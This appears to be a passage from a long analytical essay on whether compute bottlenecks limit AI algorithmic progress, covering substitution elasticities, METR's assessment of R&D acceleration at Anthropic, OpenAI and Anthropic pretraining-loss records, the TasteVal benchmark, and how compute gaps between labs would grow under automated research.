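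Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, so compute wouldn't hold research back much until labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. This seems to understate the bottleneck a little. In the table above, having 1,000 times as many researchers multiplies research input by 10 if σ is 0.83 and by 32 if σ is 1, which is already a threefold difference. Davidson's own forecast also leaves plenty of room for a bottleneck, since it gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

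A commenter on the essay noted that over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude and labour by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, the commenter argued, labour should long ago have become such a bottleneck that extra compute hardly helped. Labs should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it became cheaper, but they plainly hadn't.

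Whitfill replied that relative prices had also changed enormously, so the mix of inputs would have shifted unless they were perfect complements. This reply answers the first point better than the second. A high σ predicts a growing compute share, but labs' wish to train larger models could also explain it.

### Do experiments have to grow with frontier models?

People who expect a bottleneck have a good answer to Davidson's argument about experiments needing less compute. More efficient algorithms allow more experiments at a fixed level of capability, but not more near the frontier. If only near-frontier experiments are informative, fixed hardware still limits research.

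Davidson replies that labs may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller runs. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, this would raise the factor x. They show that a constant x doesn't affect their conditions, but if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, the number of informative experiments could grow on fixed hardware. Labour would then replace compute where the bottleneck argument assumes it can't.

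Davidson adds that the bottleneck argument "proves too much". Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run must have fallen. If these experiments were the main constraint, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

The world total may be the wrong number to use, however. Another commenter pointed out that a lab whose spending per model rises from $1 million to $100 million can still spend an extra 50% on experiments, enough for 500 runs at a thousandth of the final size. Davidson guessed that the number of near-frontier experiments within labs had stayed about the same or fallen a little, while labour, adjusted for quality and duplicated work, had grown perhaps tenfold. With a σ of about 0.7, these changes would make compute scarcer but leave extra researchers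 useful, which is roughly what labs report. Past progress is therefore compatible with both views.

Evidence from individual innovations is mixed too. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, but Gundlach and colleagues measured that growth in models with fewer than 30 million parameters. A lab could in principle have predicted the benefit from how the advantage changed with model size across small training runs.

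The gains from reinforcement learning for reasoning were harder to predict, since DeepSeek's failures with small models gave no sign of the large gains in bigger ones. The gain from the optimiser Muon lasted in larger models only if researchers chose the right settings. Researchers' skill can save compute with the Transformer and Muon, but it would have helped much less with reasoning.

Experts still treat the question as open. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They conclude from the limited data that fixed hardware would prevent an explosion if experiments need to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they don't know whether they need to grow that much. The co-authors include Davidson and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

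Coordination, as well as chips, might limit the value of extra researchers. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers could run into limits on how well they can divide, coordinate and recombine their work. In that case, extra labour would be a poor replacement for compute even if σ were high.

### A forecast in which compute does everything

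Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the bottleneck view to its limit. Their main model has no researchers in it at all:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, and 1−β plays the same role as φ. The paper uses the model to forecast the time horizon, a measure developed by the research nonprofit METR. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while compute also grew at a steady rate.

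In the model, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, because slower compute growth slows both the growth of training runs and algorithmic progress. OpenAI's spending plans imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, AI systems would manage month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

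Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption behind this contestable. They adopt it because it simplifies the mathematics and because compute is plausibly the main bottleneck. They also note that the assumption rules out runaway progress on fixed hardware from the start. The steady growth of compute and time horizons doesn't favor this assumption over others, because any input that grew at a steady rate, including staff, would fit just as well.

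They ran one test, using several sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Algorithms stay about the same within each family, and time horizons rose with training compute along roughly straight lines on logarithmic scales. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model's compute was divided between size and data. This supports the part of their model that links training compute to capability, but it doesn't test whether experimental compute produces better algorithms.

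An appendix adds researchers to the model, with a σ of 1. The forecast stays the same if hiring slows along with compute, which Whitfill and colleagues find plausible. If labour keeps growing at its old pace, the delay shrinks. For example, with a labour weight of 0.55, equal past growth in labour and compute, and a return to R&D of 1, halving the growth of compute would reduce growth in the time horizon by 36% instead of 50%. If AI systems made research labour grow faster than before, the reduction would be smaller still. The forecast is most useful for showing what would happen if researchers can't replace compute, but it isn't evidence that they can't.

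### Experiments with compute budgets

Ho and Whitfill argue that more modelling of the same poor data will not settle these questions. They propose giving groups of researchers random compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves an algorithm. Random budgets would remove the differences in staff, data and past success that make labs hard to compare. They also suggest testing how well methods found in small training runs work in large ones, and measuring how much progress comes from better data.

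Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both compute and labour within labs, but expect this to be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI agents instead of human researchers. The cheapest option they list is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Answers to that last question would have to be more precise than any manager's estimate of research output can be. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises research input by 33% if σ is 0.5, 41% if it is 1 and 47% if it is 2.58. Larger changes are more informative. Cutting a team's compute to a tenth would reduce its research input to 18%, 32% or 46% of the original in the same three cases. An experiment with human researchers would therefore need very unequal compute budgets, and enough time for the teams to adapt to them.

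No lab seems to have published such an experiment. The closest study so far, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), tests whether better judgement can save compute. It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight unpublished research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each participant decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same AI agent wrote all the code. Each had one H100 chip and up to 40 hours of computation.

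Claude Opus 5.5 did best, needing 2.3 times less compute than the best human attempt to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this compute saving has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while final scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months. The trend in compute savings probably exaggerates how quickly models are improving as researchers, because when scores have almost stopped rising, a slightly better result can correspond to a large saving in compute.

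This is direct evidence for Davidson's point about smarter workers. It doesn't provide an estimate of σ, because the participants differed in skill rather than number. Good judgement works like a multiplier on compute, so it can raise the ceiling on research even when σ is below 1, by an amount that depends on how large the multiplier can get. Jaffe and Sherburn also note that good judgement saves time on the same chip, which isn't the same as needing fewer chips, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results.

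The tasks also use very little compute compared with frontier research. Forty hours on one H100, at 40% of its theoretical speed, provide about 6 × 10^19 operations, less than a fifty-thousandth of the compute used in DeepSeek-V3's final training run. TasteVal therefore can't show whether judgement also saves compute when a method works only in large models.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, let agents choose how much of their compute budget to use. It found that runs that used more scored higher, even when the agent and the model were the same. The correlation was 0.55 over 312 runs. But an agent whose search is going well may carry on for longer, so the extra compute may be a result of success as well as a cause. Among runs that used more than three quarters of their budget, the correlation was only 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero.

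Experimenters could solve this problem by setting the budget themselves. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research agents, lets them do this. It charges an agent for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and stops its work when the money runs out. Experimenters can then change only the total budget and measure how an agent's results depend on compute.

Running many copies of the agent on each budget would vary labour as well, which is close to the experiment Cunningham and colleagues want. The results would still apply only to models small enough for the experimenters to train. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing whether an innovation works at the frontier takes a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford.

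## What happened as Anthropic and OpenAI added compute

Comparisons between labs are hard to interpret because labs differ in management, data and staff quality. Following a single lab over time removes the effect of any of these factors that stay constant. In the research equation, a lab's productivity constant θ multiplies its speed in every year, so dividing one year's speed by another's cancels it out.

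The drawback is that Anthropic and OpenAI have added chips, hired researchers and given them better AI assistants in the same few years. Suppose a lab's research compute and the work its researchers get done both rise to twice what their earlier trends predicted, and its algorithms then improve twice as fast. Exponents of 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for labour fit this result exactly, but so do 0.8 for compute and 0.2 for labour. Telling them apart would require data from a period when compute and labour grew at different rates.

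### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of a single lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examines whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not what compute contributes. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

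*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to keep out information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The published text therefore includes METR's conclusions but only part of its reasoning.

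The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

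Anthropic's own staff had reached a similar figure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. The private version had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Both estimates relied on Anthropic's data, so METR's isn't independent confirmation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

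### Did Anthropic really speed up?

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The choice of starting date may also matter. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models. METR's baseline starts a month earlier, so almost all of it falls within this period of faster industry-wide progress.

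The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), points out that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models didn't start improving faster until late 2025, when their pace also increased by a factor of about two. On this reading, Anthropic started using large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did, and neither AI assistants nor extra research compute would be needed to explain the change. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model by February 2025 and had reportedly rebuilt OpenAI's method months before that, so for this explanation to hold, it must have waited a long time before using the method at scale.

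Another possibility is that Anthropic made one large jump rather than a lasting change of pace. In spring 2026 it introduced Mythos, a class of models larger than Opus, its previous top class. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered an unusual rise in training compute as one possible explanation for the jump. If a bigger training run caused it, the jump would not be evidence of algorithmic progress.

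Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the released models alone fit a single jump, but that the unreleased models in METR's data do not. Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. Some lasting acceleration therefore seems likely, but its size depends on how much of the rise one attributes to Mythos.

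METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The reasons for this guess are redacted.

### What a doubling would require

For overall progress to double, algorithmic progress has to more than double, because training compute also contributes to better models. If algorithms accounted for two thirds of the earlier pace, as Greenblatt estimates, and training compute kept growing as before, algorithms had to improve about 2.35 times as fast to produce the 1.9-fold speedup that METR measured. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a figure of 2.5 to 3 for a full doubling.

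Research labour has to rise even further if research compute stays on its old path. With an exponent of 0.55 on labour, researchers would have to get 4.7 times as much done for algorithms to improve 2.35 times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, uses equal exponents and gets a factor of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the productivity gain needed by now may be about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold.

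If Anthropic also raised its research compute to 2.35 times its old trend, a 2.35-fold gain in labour would be enough to explain the measured acceleration. The effect of AI implied by that acceleration therefore depends heavily on how much research compute grew. Redwood Research's Greenblatt had earlier thought it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's technical staff four times as productive. If research compute increased greatly, both METR's measurement and Greenblatt's doubt could be right.

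METR's published text seems to leave open whether more research compute contributed to Anthropic's acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's reply to METR, lists only two statements by METR about research compute. The first is that growth in training compute, which excludes compute for experiments, didn't cause the acceleration. The second is that METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli agrees with the second statement but thinks it is true because Anthropic can buy more research compute. METR's analysis of bottlenecks is redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether it assumed such purchases.

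### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli argues that AI and extra research compute should share the credit for the acceleration. The argument starts from Greenblatt's formula, with H for the number of staff, K for how many times more productive AI makes them, and C for research compute:

speed of progress ∝ (K · H)^0.55 × C^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the staff's productivity, so that they produce twice as many ideas worth testing. An extra chip is then 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as useful as before. If chips cost the same and Anthropic values each improvement as much as it did, it should keep buying compute until C has doubled too, because an extra chip is then only as useful as it was at the start.

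Progress is then twice as fast. The higher productivity contributes a factor of 1.46 and the extra compute a factor of 1.37. On a logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add, productivity accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Dividing that 80% in the same proportions gives 44 percentage points for AI and 36 for research compute. Other causes account for the remaining 20.

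One of the staff METR interviewed said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Another reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". These remarks suggest that Anthropic is running more experiments, but they don't show how much compute those experiments use.

The result depends heavily on the exponents and on how freely Anthropic can buy compute. The table shows how METR's 80 points would divide under different assumptions, with Tadepalli's formula otherwise unchanged.

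| Assumption | Points for AI | Points for research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's main case | 44 | 36 |
| Compute exponent of 0.3 | 56 | 24 |
| Compute exponent of 0.7 | 24 | 56 |
| The cost of extra compute doubles each time research compute doubles | 62 | 18 |
| The cost of extra compute rises 2.5-fold each time research compute doubles | 64 | 16 |
| Research compute stays on its old trend | 80 | 0 |

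Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 the lowest and highest exponents that are somewhat plausible. Tadepalli argues against a much lower compute exponent because AI companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute. If labs spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, compute's exponent should be above one half, which would give compute more credit than in the main case.

Tadepalli considers a constant cost of compute the assumption most likely to be false. A lab that wants more research compute at short notice has to outbid other buyers or take chips from training and from customers, and both get more expensive the more it needs. Even so, Tadepalli thinks the cost would have to rise implausibly steeply for AI to get most of the credit for the joint gain. If researchers and compute are poor substitutes, the case for buying more compute is even stronger, and AI's share of the gain stays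 below 75% even if the cost quadruples with every doubling of compute.

Anthropic may also have been slow to adjust its research compute. But for AI to account for 80% of the joint gain, Anthropic must have made less than a third of the ideal increase after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe because the lab's managers constantly argue about how to allocate chips.

A less obvious assumption is that Anthropic's research budget can grow as research becomes more valuable. If the budget were fixed, the same formula implies that Anthropic should not buy any extra compute, because the best split would always be 45% on compute and 55% on staff, however productive AI made them. Anthropic's budget is not fixed, but investors and chip suppliers limit how fast it can grow.

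Anthropic's spending casts more doubt on the 36 points. Research compute was already growing quickly in the slower period, so it could contribute to an acceleration only by rising above its old trend. Anthropic's total compute spending grew about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025. It was almost exactly on that trend in the first half of 2026 and about a third above it in the third quarter. If research kept a constant share of spending, this extra third would have made research only about 14% faster, and only from the summer on.

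The comparison is rough because it counts dollars rather than chips and the early and late figures may not cover exactly the same costs. Anthropic could also have moved compute from serving customers to research, but its fast revenue growth would have made that harder. Unless it moved a lot, the extra research compute probably explains much less of the acceleration than Tadepalli's main case implies.

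METR and Tadepalli also differ over what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had given its researchers more to test, then without AI neither contribution would have happened, and METR could reasonably attribute all 80 points to AI. Tadepalli's split instead estimates how much slower progress would have been if something had stopped Anthropic from buying the chips. Tadepalli concludes that regulators who want to slow AI development should limit research compute.

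That second question is closer to the question about rich and poor labs, but the split can't serve as evidence on it, because Tadepalli assumes that compute speeds up research with an exponent of 0.45 and infers how much compute Anthropic must have bought from what a sensible lab would do. Data on the company's actual research compute before and after October 2025 would be much more informative. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations check its figures on how it allocates compute. A series of these figures, starting before the acceleration, would show whether research compute rose above trend.

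### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different kind of record from inside a lab, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, the loss over N tokens is

loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p

Loss, also called log-perplexity or prediction error, would be 0.69 for a model that always gave the right token a probability of 50%. OpenAI measured it before reinforcement learning, so it shows improvements in pretraining alone.

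*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means the probability that models gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year at first, and then at a rate of 17% a year. The factor of seven is uncertain, because other ways to fit the trend give factors from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

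The graph by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham is weaker evidence of faster research than it looks, because it plots loss against release date rather than training compute, and a larger training run lowers loss even if the algorithms stay the same. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs, an analyst would need each model's training compute as well as its loss.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that requires no faster research. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. In March 2026 it had a new model, code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements that human researchers had accumulated, and then used the compute it had been unable to exploit in a few quick steps up in scale. The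 timing fits, because the bend in METR's graph comes at about the same time as Spud.

A lab's new methods show up in its loss record only when it trains a new base model with them. If gw is right, the dates of OpenAI's models can therefore be very misleading about when its researchers found better methods. OpenAI's R&D compute spending nearly doubled in 2025, but its pretraining loss barely changed that year. Someone comparing the two would have concluded that research compute had no effect, even if OpenAI's researchers were finding better methods all along. In 2026, the same person would have credited that year's compute with several years of discoveries.

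### Anthropic's record and what loss misses

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, written by its chief science officer. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. That fits gw's explanation, because a lab that never stopped improving its base models would have less to catch up on. The two companies used different test data, so we can't tell from their losses which had the better pretraining.

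Loss also doesn't measure most of what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised models' scores on Epoch AI's index but hardly changed their loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the index. That 22-point difference is about a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

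OpenAI's loss curve bends sharply in early 2026, but neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own index shows a break then. In a research note of 5 December, METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that this can raise benchmark scores even when loss changes little. If so, loss and benchmark scores measure partly different kinds of progress, and a lab could speed up on one but not the other.

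Neither loss nor benchmark scores alone can show whether more compute speeds up algorithmic progress. Loss leaves out the methods behind reasoning models, and benchmark scores combine the effects of those methods with everything else that affects performance. Both measures would have to be compared at known amounts of compute, and Kaplan's post gives one useful limit.

### Training runs below 10^26 operations

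Kaplan discloses that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He also says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. This seems to contradict Mertens and colleagues, who attributed 80–90% of the performance of the best models to training compute.

A rough calculation shows why Kaplan's statement is plausible. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. A 2026 Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations used at most five times as many. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, they improved 216-fold in three years, and the larger training run accounts for less than a quarter of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. At the older estimate of threefold a year, it accounts for about a third. The calculation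 compares models from different labs, and Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26 operations.

Mertens and colleagues compared models much further apart in size. By their estimates, GPT-4.5 used almost 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, so compute was bound to explain most of the difference. Compute contributes more to progress in periods when labs increase it more. Most progress can therefore come from scale in some years and from algorithms in others, even if both remain as useful as before.

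Errors in the compute estimates account for part of the disagreement, because the figure for a single model can change which side the result supports. The doubtful figure for GPT-4.5 is about 40 times the limit that Kaplan gives for most Claude models. If the best model of early 2025 had used 10^26 operations, scale would explain about two thirds of the rise in log-odds. It explains roughly a quarter if the endpoint is DeepSeek-V3 with its corrected compute.

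The data from Mertens and colleagues end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, whereas Kaplan's claim covers the period in which reinforcement learning produced some of the largest gains. Whether those gains count as algorithmic depends partly on the definition, because reinforcement learning is a new method that also uses training compute.

Scale-dependent innovations raise a similar problem, because how much of their benefit counts as scale depends on the model size at which an analyst measures them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies remeasure their progress every few months, which would keep this effect small. The effect should also matter less for the recent Claude models than for the comparison between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, because training compute has grown less across the Claude models.

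Compute could still have mattered to Anthropic even though its final training runs were small. The company spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, assuming that an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its theoretical speed, so the 2025 spending would cover about 29 such runs. Most of that money must have paid for something other than a few final runs, such as experiments, generating data and training models that Anthropic never released.

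Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's budget suggests that its managers agree. They kept buying research compute when they could have spent the money on much larger training runs or more staff. This is evidence that well-informed people think experiments are valuable, but they could be wrong about how much each extra chip contributes, and they may be buying some chips to avoid falling behind competitors who buy just as many.

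## What today's comparisons imply for automated research

At all the labs discussed so far, people have done most of the research. More chips let these labs run more experiments, but they could add researchers only by hiring. Once AI systems do the research, a lab with more chips can run more AI systems as researchers as well as more experiments. Comparisons between today's labs may therefore understate how much a compute advantage will speed up algorithmic progress.

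No lab has fully automated its research yet. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (November 2026) describes AI agents that write code, run experiments and sometimes propose their own ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### Researchers that run on chips

With AI researchers, a lab's research labour L has two parts:

L = H + A · I / c

H is the number of human researchers, I is the inference compute the lab uses to run AI researchers, and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher with today's algorithms. A is the quality of the lab's algorithms, starting at 1. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. This is a simplification, because methods that reduce the compute needed for training don't always reduce the compute needed to run the finished model.

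In the earlier formula, research input is E^0.45 × L^0.55, where E is the compute spent on experiments and L is labour. Suppose labs A and B have equally good algorithms and 1,000 human researchers each, but A has ten times as much compute both for experiments and for AI researchers. If A's AI researchers do the work of 9,000 people, B's do the work of 900. Total labour is then 10,000 at A and 1,900 at B, a ratio of 5.3, so A's research is about 7 times as fast (10^0.45 × 5.3^0.55).

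| AI labour at the rich lab, in human researchers | AI labour at the poor lab | Rich lab's speed relative to the poor lab's | The same, with a penalty for parallel work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.8× | 2.8× |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.9× | 3.3× |
| 9,000 | 900 | 7.0× | 4.4× |
| 99,000 | 9,900 | 9.5× | 5.2× |
| No humans at either lab | No humans at either lab | 10× | 5.3× |

Because large teams duplicate work and wait for one another's results, the last column assumes that ten times as many researchers get only about 3.2 times as much done (the square root of ten).

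The lab with less compute does best when humans do all the work, because it has as many researchers as its competitor. It loses that parity as AI labour grows.

An informal estimate from an online discussion of these questions gives similar numbers. With a fixed human staff, a lab with a fifth of the compute would make algorithmic progress about 2 times slower. After full automation, it would be about 3.5 times slower. The compute exponents follow from solving 5^x = 2 and 5^x = 3.5:

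x = ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 and x = ln 3.5 / ln 5 = 0.78

For a tenfold gap in compute, these exponents give speed ratios of 10^0.43, or about 2.7, and 10^0.78, or about 6.

Neither exponent was measured. The estimate for full automation is based on numbers behind AI 2027, a forecast scenario, which imply an exponent of 0.43 for experiments and 0.32 for the number of AI researchers. Together, these exponents imply that the lab with a fifth of the compute would progress 3.3 times more slowly. The estimate rounds this up to 3.5, based on guesses that experiments will matter more once AI does the research and that a lab with too few chips may also have slower or less capable AI researchers.

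### How far ahead the rich lab would get

These ratios apply only while the two labs' algorithms are equally good. As before, the growth advantage of the lab with more compute shrinks as it pulls ahead, but its better algorithms now also let it run more AI researchers on the same chips.

Let C be all the compute a fully automated lab spends on research, and p the exponent on the number of AI researchers. If the lab always divides its chips between experiments and AI researchers in the same way, its research input is proportional to C^(0.45+p) × A^p. With λ = 1 and φ = 0, as in the earlier example, the two labs grow at the same rate once

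A₁/A₂ = (C₁/C₂)^((0.45+p)/(1−p))

With the penalty for parallel work, p is 0.275 and the exponent is exactly 1, so a lab with ten times the compute ends up with algorithms ten times as good. With human researchers, they were only 2.8 times as good. Without the penalty, p is 0.55 and they would eventually be about 170 times as good.

The lag in time doesn't depend on p. If compute triples every year at both labs, the poor lab needs 25 months to reach the amount of compute the rich lab has today, and its algorithms will then be as good as the rich lab's are now. In the earlier example, where both labs had equal and growing human staffs, the lag was eleven months. Full automation would therefore more than double the lag, although the increase would take a few years to appear in full.

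All this assumes that progress doesn't run away, which requires φ + λp to be below 1. If the sum is 1 or more, the lead never settles.

### Penalties, scarce experiments and better models

Nobody has measured the penalty for parallel work, and Phil Trammell calls it a missing parameter in models of an intelligence explosion in his report for Epoch AI. A harsher penalty would shrink the rich lab's lead, but even if extra AI researchers were useless, the rich lab could run ten times as many experiments and would be 2.8 times as fast as the poor lab.

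A compute advantage would be worth more if experiments were the scarce input, even though the rich lab's extra AI researchers would mostly wait for results. With AI researchers plentiful everywhere, the number of experiments would determine how fast each lab moved, and the rich lab could run ten times as many.

The elasticity of substitution σ therefore matters less here than in the debate about runaway progress. In the standard formula, multiplying both inputs by ten multiplies research output by ten, whatever σ is. A fully automated lab gets both inputs from its chips, so ten times the compute would make its research ten times as fast if there were no penalty for parallel work.

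The exception is if experiments are informative only when they are close in scale to a lab's own largest models. A lab with less compute could then run as many informative experiments as its competitor by training smaller models.

Labs with more compute can train better models, so their automated researchers may also be better. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds as much AI research labour as 15–30% more inference compute, in logarithmic terms. They also find that ten times the training compute raises a model's score by about 15 points. Together, these figures imply that automated researchers at a lab with ten times the training compute would do between 9 and 90 times as much work per chip.

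That range is probably a poor guide to actual labs. The first estimate combines two older studies that used different tasks and models, and labs don't always train larger models when they could. But the range shows that the quality of AI researchers could matter as much as their number. A lab with less compute could rent a competitor's released models as research assistants, but not the ones the competitor keeps for internal use.

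Copying narrows the gap less when the leader moves faster. Suppose a follower needs four months to rebuild a new method. If the leader improves sixfold a year, it gains another 1.8-fold in that time. If it makes twice as many doublings a year, which is a 36-fold improvement, it gains 3.3-fold. Greater secrecy would lengthen the delay.

### Can better judgement replace experiments?

Automated researchers that choose experiments well need to run fewer, which could make a chip shortage less serious. TasteVal, the benchmark described earlier, measures this ability as a compute multiplier. A model has a multiplier of 2 if it needs half as much chip time as the best human expert to reach the same score.

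Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released since 2023. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03 and o1 had 0.07, which means the experts could match o1's final result with about 7% of its compute. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier is 2.3, roughly 75 times GPT-4's, an improvement made in about three years.

The models still had weaknesses as researchers. The best human participants measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. In a harder version of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to judge their own progress without a clear score, as researchers usually do. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, though with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant.

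The models also didn't invent anything. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by comparing them with the published literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods, and some changed one of those methods, but none contained a new component. Neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined several and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent and test something new.

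Improvements in AI judgement won't necessarily help labs with little compute catch up. If two labs use equally good AI researchers, both get the same multiplier and the ratio of their research speeds stays the same. If the lab with less compute also has weaker models, the gap widens. Multipliers have recently been doubling every three months. At that pace, a lab whose models are seven months behind has a fivefold disadvantage in judgement. If it also has a tenfold disadvantage in compute, its experiments would be worth a fiftieth of its competitor's. With an exponent of 0.45, the competitor would be 5.8 times as fast, compared with 2.8 times from the compute gap alone.

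The recent doubling time probably overstates progress, for the reasons given earlier. At the older pace of one doubling every 14 months, a seven-month lag would raise the ratio from 2.8 to only about 3.3.

A lab can also use inference compute to get some improvement in a model's judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 5.0 think for much longer between experiments, which raised its multiplier by a factor of 1.38 and the total cost by 53%, though the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no gain. The extra thinking also uses chips, so the lab is still limited by its compute budget.

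TasteVal's costs suggest that chips will make up a larger share of research costs as AI does more of the work. An attempt by a human expert cost $9,123 on average, of which at most $100, about 1%, was for chip time. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, so the same $100 would be about a third. Experiments at frontier labs already cost much more than this, but replacing salaries with cheaper AI labour would still raise chips' share of the total.

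### Epoch AI's test of invention

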